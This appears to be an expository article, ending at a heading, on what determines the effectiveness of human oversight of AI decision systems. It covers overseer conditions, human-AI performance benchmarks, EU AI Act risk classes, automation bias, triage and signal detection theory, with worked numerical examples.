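# What determines the effectiveness of human oversight of AI systems

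## What human oversight is and what its effectiveness could depend on

In human oversight of an AI system, a person, the overseer, is assigned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce the harm it may cause. Overseers include radiologists who check the findings of a scan-reading program and employees who monitor a fleet of driverless cars from a control room. Lawmakers and companies rely on overseers to catch mistakes that engineers could not remove beforehand. Overseers often miss these mistakes, and researchers in psychology, law, medicine and computer science have offered different explanations of what makes oversight effective.

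Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has named somebody for the role, trained them and given them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice a strange output is not exercising oversight. Monitoring means watching the system's behaviour and outputs against some standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening includes correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else, and having the system retrained or redesigned. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

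Their main example is a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the program's report on one patient works in what they call the real-time layer. A developer who notices accuracy falling across many patients and retrains the program works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who orders retraining based on patient reports works in a compliance layer. One person can hold several roles, so the radiologist may both use the program and oversee it.

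### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the system's output takes effect only after that person approves it. At a job centre, for instance, a program may recommend whether a jobseeker should get a training course, but a caseworker makes the final decision. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself and the person monitors it and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a control-room employee who oversees self-driving cars in this way. The cars call on the employee in critical situations. The employee can then choose another route or bring the car to a safe state, but the car makes split-second decisions itself. Unlike the caseworker, who sees every case, the control-room employee depends on the cars to raise the right ones.

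Some writers add a position "over the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as people setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need similar oversight, in which a person sets rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts.

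### Four conditions for an effective overseer

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an overseer needs four things to avert a risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would help. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning intentions that suit the role, above all the wish to reduce risk.

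Suppose that a university uses an AI tool to rank applicants and appoints an admissions officer to oversee it. The tool misreads a foreign transcript and puts a strong applicant near the bottom. There are four ways for the officer to fail that applicant:

- She corrects the ranking, but the committee works from the tool's original list. She lacks causal power, like a worker whose stop button is dead.
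- Her screen shows scores without transcripts, so nothing tells her that this score is wrong. She lacks epistemic access.
- The transcript is on her screen, but it is the four-hundredth of a dull day and her mind has wandered. She lacks self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over autonomous vehicles, a job that can be so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive.
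- She sees the error and leaves it, because she would rather admit fewer foreign students. Her intentions do not fit the role. In the harsher example that Sterz and colleagues use, a racist overseer deliberately overwrites the high rankings of people of colour.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list of conditions because they treat it as something that helps a person meet them, by gaining knowledge, keeping control and using power well. They also argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If they are right, a hospital that gives its overseer no working way to stop a system cannot fairly blame that overseer for the harm the system causes.

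The conditions are more useful for diagnosing problems with oversight than for measuring its effectiveness. The definitions use words like "sufficient" and "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough in a given setting. They defend this vagueness by arguing that an overseer needs different things for a factory robot than for an admissions tool. But two admissions officers could both meet the four conditions to a reasonable degree while one catches far more errors than the other, and someone would have to count results to detect the difference.

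### Two benchmarks of success

A lenient benchmark for oversight requires that the human and the AI together do no worse than the human alone, which shows whether adding the AI made performance worse. A more ambitious benchmark requires that they do better than the AI alone, to show that the overseer improves on the AI's performance.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out the formal version for yes-or-no decisions. Write Pr(H), Pr(A) and Pr(F) for the probability that the human's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are correct. The pair beats the AI alone if Pr(F) > Pr(A), and it beats the human alone if Pr(F) > Pr(H). When both inequalities hold, Campagner and colleagues speak of synergy. (The lenient benchmark needs only Pr(F) ≥ Pr(H).)

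If the final decision follows the human and the AI whenever they agree, the accuracy of the human, the AI and the pair can differ only because of cases where the human and the AI disagree. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when the overseer's overrides correct more AI errors than they introduce. It is more accurate than the human alone exactly when accepting the AI's answer corrects more human errors than it introduces.

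The benchmarks can differ, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 scans, a radiologist working alone judges 800 correctly and a program judges 900 correctly. Both are right on 740 and both are wrong on 40, so they disagree on the other 220.

| | Radiologist overrides the program | Radiologist accepts the program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right, program wrong (60 scans) | 30 correct decisions | 30 errors |
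| Program right, radiologist wrong (160 scans) | 50 errors | 110 correct decisions |

Together, the radiologist and the program decide 740 + 30 + 110 = 880 scans correctly, 80 more than the radiologist alone and 20 fewer than the program alone. A hospital that used to rely on radiologists would call the arrangement a success, but an engineer considering running the program unattended would conclude that the radiologist makes the results worse.

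Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over humans alone was large when the AI was stronger than the human, but there was no gain when the human was stronger. These averages are only indirect evidence about oversight, because the pool covers many kinds of collaboration, including creative work, and results varied widely between experiments.

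The benchmarks can also diverge when the AI performs worse than the human. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of a risk score that advises a judge on cash bail. The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and algorithms that replaced the judge did worse. The judge with the tool therefore appears to do better than the AI alone, but no better than the judge alone.

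As an AI improves, it becomes harder for a human overseer to improve on what the AI would do alone. If a program is right 99 per cent of the time, then in a thousand outputs there are ten errors for the overseer to catch and 990 correct outputs that the overseer could wrongly change. In their analysis of seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI could make people less willing to correct it.

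Both benchmarks are usually based on the number of errors, but Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by harm. If each of the radiologist's 30 correct overrides caught a haemorrhage the AI had missed, and each of the 50 incorrect ones led to an unnecessary second scan, oversight made patients safer even though it increased the total number of errors.

### Risk level, human capacity or working conditions

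One view ties the effectiveness of oversight to the system's formal risk level. Regulators sort AI systems or their uses into classes by expected harm and attach duties to each class. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This approach is appealing because overseers have limited attention, which should go where mistakes would do the most harm.

Xie and Cullen (2025) write in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that a system's official risk class only partly determines how good its oversight is, and that it also matters whether people can identify "moments that call for reflection, restraint, or ethical consideration". They do not say that risk levels are useless or that human capacity could replace them.

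Xie and Cullen argue that laws and guidelines tend to be written for professional settings, such as a clinician approving a diagnosis, while most people meet AI in recommendations and social media feeds, where nobody supervises each decision. Regulators seem to assume that the public already has the discernment to cope, and provide no way to develop it. People also bring their own desires, fears and interests to AI systems, so good oversight sometimes means restraining a demand instead of correcting an output. (A manager might ask for a ranking of staff by their likelihood of falling ill. Even if the ranking were accurate, the request would be the problem.) Xie and Cullen conclude that education at every level, from school to professional training and lifelong learning, should cultivate this discernment. They expect it to outlast particular technologies and to cost less than constantly revising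 safeguards.

The point about restraint is the most valuable part of the argument. A regulator assigns a risk class before any particular case arises, and an ethically serious case can occur in a system that nobody classed as dangerous. Noticing such a case takes what ethics educators call ethical sensitivity. However, Xie and Cullen acknowledge that the paper is conceptual and offers no data, and that tools for measuring this sensitivity are still in development. They also give no figures for the claim about cost.

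Xie and Cullen also use the word "oversight" so broadly that it covers nearly everyone who clicks, shares or consents, whereas Gaube and colleagues reserve it for people with an assigned role. For an assigned overseer, the capacity that Xie and Cullen describe would fall mostly under epistemic access and fitting intentions. It does not provide causal power, so an overseer could recognise when restraint is needed and still have no means of stopping the system.

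Xie and Cullen cite *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) for their sentence about risk level and human capacity, but the paper does not support that claim. It is about a conflict between a strategic decision-maker, such as a politician who introduces an algorithm at job centres to pursue social goals, and a practical one, the caseworker who makes the final decision about each jobseeker. It does not discuss formal risk levels or examine whether people can recognise when to show restraint.

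Tschiatschek and colleagues' evidence comes from a simulation on 506 records of Boston housing data, with no human participants. They trained models to predict well while limiting the influence of two sensitive attributes, one of them the proportion of Black residents. They found that quite different weightings of these fairness goals produced decisions that differed in no more than 1 per cent of cases. An overseer allowed to change even 1 per cent of decisions can therefore shift which values the system serves. In another run, they corrected the model's recommendations to match the recorded outcomes, as a knowledgeable caseworker might, and the fairness measures got worse. They attributed this to bias in the data.

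This supports the related point that overseers make ethical and political decisions, and that adding a human does not guarantee an ethical result. It also complicates Xie and Cullen's thesis in one respect, because a caseworker who reflects carefully and follows her own values may defeat goals that were not hers to set. The thesis has not yet been tested, so it rests on reasoning alone.

The effectiveness of oversight could also depend on the organisation around the overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interface design second. Sterz and colleagues write that time pressure, badly designed jobs and conflicting roles undermine overseers, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output.

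These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. Two hospitals might use the same scan-reading program for the same purpose, yet radiologists at one might catch a much larger share of its errors. The risk class is the same at both hospitals, so it cannot explain the difference. If the overseers' capacity explains it, radiologists who move from one hospital to the other should catch about the same share of errors as before, whereas if working conditions explain it, their share should become similar to that of their new colleagues.

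## How risk classification assigns oversight

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk class determines whether anyone has a legal duty to oversee it. The Act bans a few practices, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and regulates most other systems lightly. It divides the high-risk duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

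### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. A program that looks for bleeding in head scans would usually qualify this way, as a medical device. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A tool that ranks university applicants qualifies this way because admissions are on the list.

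Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of that purpose includes instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers assess their own systems, and national authorities supervise them. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in the small print while advertising the system for them. Deployers can also make a system high-risk. If a university sets up a general writing assistant to rank applicants, it takes on the provider's obligations.

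An exception covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether the exception applies, and must document this assessment and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to reduce the information that providers must register, but kept both duties.

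### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Most of these abilities fall under what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

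Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The Act sets no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no share of errors that an overseer must catch.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every class. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change by the burden on smaller companies. The same passage calls for literacy to start in education and continue through lifelong learning, much as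 Xie and Cullen do, but the amendment leaves most of that work to encouragement. (Whether such training makes people better overseers is a separate question.)

The amendment ties the competence required of human overseers more closely to a system's risk class. The overseer of a high-risk system must be competent to do the job. For other systems, employers must support the learning of those who check the output, but don't have to ensure that they reach a particular level of competence.

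| Article | Who has the duty | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | All | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14, design for oversight | Providers | High-risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26, assigning overseers | Deployers | High-risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

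The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

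Article 14 does not apply to every high-risk system. For some products, such as vehicles, legislators left the requirements to separate safety laws, and the Digital Omnibus moved machinery into that group. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Automation bias in the Act

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their legal analysis, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), draws on existing psychological research and finds several weaknesses in the provision.

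The Act makes providers responsible for raising awareness of automation bias, but many of its causes are outside their control. Providers can change the interface and instructions, while deployers control the overseer's workload, training, accountability and social environment. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could plausibly read a duty to raise awareness into the article's words "competence, training, and authority", but no court is bound to do so.

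Awareness is also a weak requirement, because a provider might consider a warning in the manual sufficient. The wording leaves out measures that may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as a hospital giving radiologists fewer scans per hour. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because the article demands that oversight be effective.

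Enforcement would be difficult even under that reading. If a caseworker accepts one wrong recommendation, the mistake may come from automation bias, a gap in knowledge or a hard case. Showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and recreating a workplace for an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs of an inattentive overseer.

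An investigator would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider of hiring software that promises to select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's measure. With such small numbers, an overseer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether she deferred to the machine or used her judgement.

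The provision covers excessive trust in AI systems, but the Act does not mention that people also sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to override them too often. Telling the hypothetical radiologist who made 30 correct overrides and 50 incorrect ones to resist the program more often would not improve the radiologist's performance.

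Their most serious objection concerns the boundary of the high-risk class. One condition for the Annex III exception covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A provider can therefore rely on the presence of a human to take a system out of the high-risk class, even though automation bias may lead that person to follow the system anyway. Article 14, including its provision on automation bias, then no longer applies. The Act's criteria for high-risk systems also leave out whether a system's design encourages overreliance.

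Data protection law takes more account of how decisions are made in practice. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can count as an automated decision if the later human decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. As a remedy within the Act, they propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for this bias could be the best safeguard, but doubt that legislators would impose the cost.

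### The case for classes

The main argument for classification is that human attention is scarce. A large organisation may use hundreds of AI tools and cannot assign a trained overseer to each one. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. If the estimate is right and the classes are roughly accurate, organisations can concentrate their overseers on a small share of the tools they use.

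Duties also have to be predictable. An engineer must build a stop function before the first case arrives, and a hospital must hire and train overseers months ahead. If a rule required oversight only once a case turned out to be ethically serious, the requirement would come too late for either to prepare. Xie and Cullen want people to recognise such cases, but this does little good unless an overseer is already in place.

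A risk class can also secure resources, such as a stop button, that an overseer cannot create through skill or good intentions. If the law requires her employer to give her authority and support, she can cite that requirement when a manager asks her to work faster. This is the best reason to expect classification to improve oversight, though the benefit depends on how strictly authorities interpret "necessary support".

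Classification can also make it harder for a company to avoid its duties by paying someone just to click "approve". According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The Annex III exception weakens this protection, since some of its conditions depend on the system's role alongside a human.

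The AI Act imposes the same general oversight duties on all high-risk systems and requires measures proportionate to the risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, go further and match the form of oversight to the level of risk. They determine that level by combining two ratings of the system. "Model influence" is the weight of the AI's output in the decision compared with other evidence. "Decision consequence" is the potential impact of a wrong decision, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm and how easily somebody could detect the error in time.

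| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |

The highest risk level calls for a "human in command", who makes the final decision and also controls when and how the organisation uses the AI. Bank lending, for example, is high-risk, so a loan officer decides each application and can pause the system if it shows systematic bias. Medium and medium-high risks call for a human in the loop. A program that predicts which students may drop out is medium-high, so a teacher or counsellor reviews its predictions before acting. Lower risks call for a human on the loop. Appointment scheduling at a clinic is low-medium, so staff step in only when something looks wrong.

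The framework is easy to use, and it treats risk as a feature of a decision instead of a permanent property of the software. However, Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate it with examples from the literature and do not measure whether overseers catch more errors when an organisation follows it. The framework also assumes that more risk calls for closer human control, whether or not a human can exercise that control. For self-driving cars, they write that manoeuvres such as collision avoidance require human confirmation or strict human authority, but a collision may be less than a second away. In an example from Langer and colleagues, a control-room employee leaves split-second decisions to the car for this reason. Giving her a veto would delay the car's response without making it safer.

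The framework is also partly circular. The consequence rating falls if errors are easy to detect before they do harm, but detection depends partly on the overseers, their tools and their workload. An organisation that overestimates its overseers would give a system too low a rating and then assign it too little oversight.

### How accurate the classes are

Classification can direct attention well only if people put systems into the right class. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a 2023 study by the German initiative appliedAI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not settle the class of the other 40 per cent. The true high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, well above the Commission's estimate for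 the market. The sample was not representative, and legislators later changed the text and added the exception for systems without significant risk, so the figures describe the draft rather than the Act as adopted.

The more recent evidence is indirect. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the Commission's guidelines on classification were due on 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May with more than 450 numbered paragraphs. A draft that long should settle many doubtful cases, but its length also indicates that the classes need a lot of interpretation. The Digital Omnibus rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because, as the European Union acknowledged, providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems qualified. The new definition excludes systems used solely for convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

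Even people who design a risk classification can apply it inconsistently. When Kandikatla and Radeljić introduce their scheme, they write that credit approval typically requires a human in the loop. But in their worked example, they classify automated credit approval as high-risk and assign it a human in command. A bank could cite the paper for either arrangement, although the two would give a loan officer different powers.

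*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) describes a mathematical weakness in grids like theirs. A grid replaces numbers with a few broad bands, so very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

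To see how a reversal happens, suppose a bank uses the grid above, with the probability of an error on one axis and its cost on the other. The bank rates a probability below 1 per cent as low and one between 1 and 10 per cent as medium. It rates a cost between €1,000 and €100,000 as medium.

- System A makes an error in 0.9 per cent of cases, and each error costs €90,000. Its rating is low-medium, and its expected loss is 0.009 × €90,000 = €810 per case.
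- System B makes an error in 1.1 per cent of cases, and each error costs €1,100. Its rating is medium, and its expected loss is 0.011 × €1,100 = €12.10 per case.

The grid assigns the bank's overseers to system B, although system A loses about 67 times as much per case. Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent errors tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI systems could plausibly fit this pattern, because developers tend to find and fix frequent, serious errors before release. The Annex III list avoids this problem because it names uses instead of multiplying ratings, but it does not rank the systems within the high-risk class.

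### What a class cannot explain

Even if every system were classified correctly, risk class could not explain differences between overseers of the same system, such as the radiologists at the two hospitals described earlier.

Statisticians express this by splitting the variation in performance into two parts. Let Y be the share of faulty outputs that an overseer catches and C the risk class of the system. Then

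Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)].

The first term on the right is the variation between class averages, and the second is the variation among overseers within the same class. Risk class can account for only the first term. That term could still matter, because high-risk status could raise the class average if it brings more staff, better training and working stop buttons.

No published study appears to link a system's formal risk class to the measured performance of its overseers, so it is unknown whether risk classification makes oversight more effective. The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody could yet have measured their effect. A simple comparison between classes would also mislead, because high-risk systems differ from others in how difficult their cases are and how expert their users are. A hospital, for example, may have skilled overseers because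 it employs doctors, regardless of how the law classifies its software.

The rule for older systems may offer a better test. After the start date, some private companies will use systems subject to Articles 14 and 26, while others will use similar systems that are exempt because they were on the market earlier and have not changed. Researchers could give overseers in both groups the same set of faulty outputs. This would hold the systems' intended purpose constant, but the comparison would need care because the older systems may have worse interfaces for reasons unrelated to the exemption.

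### Sorting single cases by risk

An organisation can also classify individual cases, which is called triage. A program estimates the risk of each output, and the overseer sees the cases with the highest estimates. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. All the reports belong to the same risk class, but the system handles most of them alone and flags for a person only those that it cannot interpret or that may be more serious than they first appeared.

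The value of reviewing a case can be written as p × s × h, where p is the probability that the output is faulty, s is the probability that the overseer would notice and correct the fault, and h is the harm that the correction would prevent. If every review takes the same time, an organisation prevents the most harm by reviewing the cases with the highest values. Many triage systems may estimate only p, often from the AI's own confidence. They could then send overseers many cases that are doubtful but harmless, or that the overseers can judge no better than the AI can.

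Using risk scores to choose which outputs to check can still bring a large gain. For example, a system might produce 10,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are faulty, and a team might be able to check 1,000 and catch 80 per cent of the faulty outputs it checks. If the team picks outputs at random, it will see about 10 faulty ones and catch about 8. If a risk score places 70 of the faulty outputs among the top 1,000 and the team checks those, it will catch about 56.

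That leaves 44 errors. The team reviewed 14 of them without catching them, and better training or more time per case might help with those. Even perfect overseers would have missed the other 30, because the score did not send them for review. A score that relies on an AI's confidence also fails to send cases for review when the AI is confident and wrong.

The score can also get worse without anybody noticing. Suppose the organisation starts to receive a new kind of case, and the score now places only 20 of the 100 faulty outputs in the top 1,000. The team catches 16 errors a day instead of 56, but its performance looks unchanged because it still catches 80 per cent of the faulty outputs it sees. A manager might conclude from the fall in corrections that the AI has improved.

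To detect that the score has deteriorated, somebody has to check a random sample of the outputs with low scores. With 100 extra checks a day, the team would find about 5 errors in 20 working days if the score still worked well, and about 14 if it had deteriorated. The checks are tedious because fewer than one in a hundred of these outputs is faulty even after the score deteriorates, and an organisation that adopted triage to save time will be tempted to drop them.

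Random checks help only if the overseer knows what to look for. A risk score usually estimates whether an output is wrong, so an accurate ranking of staff by their likelihood of falling ill may get a low score. A random sample could include the ranking, but an overseer who checked only its accuracy would approve it.

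## How an overseer tells faulty outputs from sound ones

An overseer who reviews an output rarely has proof that it is faulty. A bright patch on a head scan may be bleeding or a flaw in the image, and an applicant's low score may come from a weak application or a misread transcript. Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect physical signals such as faint tones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study overseers.

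The theory distinguishes two reasons an overseer may miss a fault. She may be unable to tell the faulty output from a sound one, or she may notice something odd but decide it is not enough to act on.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A review can end in four ways:

| | Overseer flags the output | Overseer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

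The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of sound outputs that she flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100 per cent by flagging everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how to test people who work with AI, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion.

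### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose each output gives the overseer evidence of a fault, which she could place on a scale from weak to strong. Faulty outputs usually give stronger evidence than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same width.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the overseer can only guess. The criterion, c, is the point on the scale above which she flags an output, measured from halfway between the peaks. An overseer with a high criterion needs strong evidence, and one with a negative criterion flags outputs on slight suspicion. The two rates are

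H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Lowering c raises both rates together. An overseer can catch more faults without more false alarms only if d' rises. A researcher who knows both rates can also work backwards to d' and c.

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. The overseer should flag an output when accepting it has the higher expected cost. This means flagging when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

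β* = (share sound / share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Evidence at point x on the scale is e^(d'x) times as likely when the output is faulty as when it is sound. Setting this ratio equal to β* gives the best criterion, c = ln β* / d'. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses a fuller formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

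### A worked example

For example, if a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are faulty, an overseer with a d' of 1.5 and a criterion of 0 catches 77 per cent of the faults, or about 15. She also wrongly flags 23 per cent of the sound outputs, or about 222, so only about one in fifteen of the outputs she flags is faulty.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then β* = (980/20) × (1/10) = 4.9, and the best criterion is ln 4.9 / 1.5, or about 1.06. The overseer then wrongly flags only about 34 sound outputs, but she catches only about 8 of the 20 faults (38 per cent).

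If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten, her mistakes do about 159 units of harm in total, including 120 from the 12 faults she misses out of 20. With a criterion of 0, she would catch about 15 faults and might seem less negligent to an outsider, but her extra false alarms would raise the total to about 267. Accepting all 1,000 outputs unread would do 200 units of harm, so an overseer who catches 15 faults can do more harm than having no overseer.

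With a d' of 3 and the same costs, the best criterion is about 0.53. The overseer then catches 83 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags about 21 outputs. The missed faults and wrong flags together cost about 54 units. The table shows the best an overseer can do under different assumptions.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | d' | Best c | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged (of 980) |
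|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.59 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 8 | 34 |
| 49 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 15 | 222 |
| 100 | 1.5 | −0.48 | 18 | 384 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.53 | 17 | 21 |

### Stakes, skill and information

If a miss is considered as bad as 100 false alarms instead of ten, an overseer with a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 who sets her criterion optimally catches 18 faults instead of 8, but she also flags 384 sound outputs. If the ratio stays at ten and her sensitivity doubles, she catches nearly as many faults, with fewer false alarms than she had at the lower sensitivity. A high-risk label may lower overseers' criterion for flagging outputs by persuading them that mistakes are serious, but the label alone does not make faulty outputs easier to tell from sound ones.

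An experiment on unfair pay decisions supports this distinction. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026), 247 people reviewed pay-rise decisions by a fictional panel of supervisors. Participants first learned how employees' performance scores should determine the decisions. They then went through 256 close cases, each showing the employee's scores, name and portrait, and flagged decisions that might be biased. Their average d' was 1.66.

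Participants flagged denied rises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved a rise. Their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before flagging a decision, was 0.52 lower for denials, which do more harm. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell unjust decisions from just ones, was about the same for both. At these values, a typical participant would catch about 83 per cent of unjust denials and 66 per cent of unjust rises, and would wrongly flag about 24 per cent of just denials and 11 per cent of just rises. When the experiment was repeated, the criterion differed by only 0.24. Across their first three studies, Jakob and colleagues found that harm had a large effect on the criterion and a small one on sensitivity. A human panel made the pay decisions, so the result applies to AI oversight only by analogy.

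A label can still raise sensitivity if it brings more time or better tools. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for monitoring: relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. An admissions officer who can see only scores may gain more from seeing the transcripts than from any amount of skill. If an overseer combines independent pieces of evidence perfectly, the square of her sensitivity equals the sum of the squared sensitivities that each piece would give alone. Four pieces that would each give a d' of 1.5 together give √(4 × 1.5²) = 3, enough to move her from the second row of the table to the last.

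A warning tool gives the overseer more information. Suppose that in the worked example a tool marks 80 per cent of the faulty outputs and 10 per cent of the sound ones. About 14 per cent of the marked outputs are then faulty, against fewer than half a per cent of the unmarked ones. Douer and Meyer explain that the overseer should use a lower criterion after a warning than without one. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, her best criterion is about −0.33 after a warning and 2.06 without one. She would then catch about 14 faults instead of 8, with almost the same number of false alarms, provided that her mistakes and the tool's are independent.

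Real overseers would probably gain less. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people move their criterion in the direction a warning calls for, but not far enough.

Even a perfect overseer may have little to add when a system is far better than she is at telling the two kinds of case apart. Douer and Meyer measure a person's contribution by how uncertain her choices remain once the system's output is known. If she always follows the system, her contribution is zero, whatever her formal authority. In two laboratory experiments, people mostly contributed as much as the theory predicted, but those who were poor at telling the cases apart relied too little on a much better system and so contributed more than they should have.

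### When faults are rare

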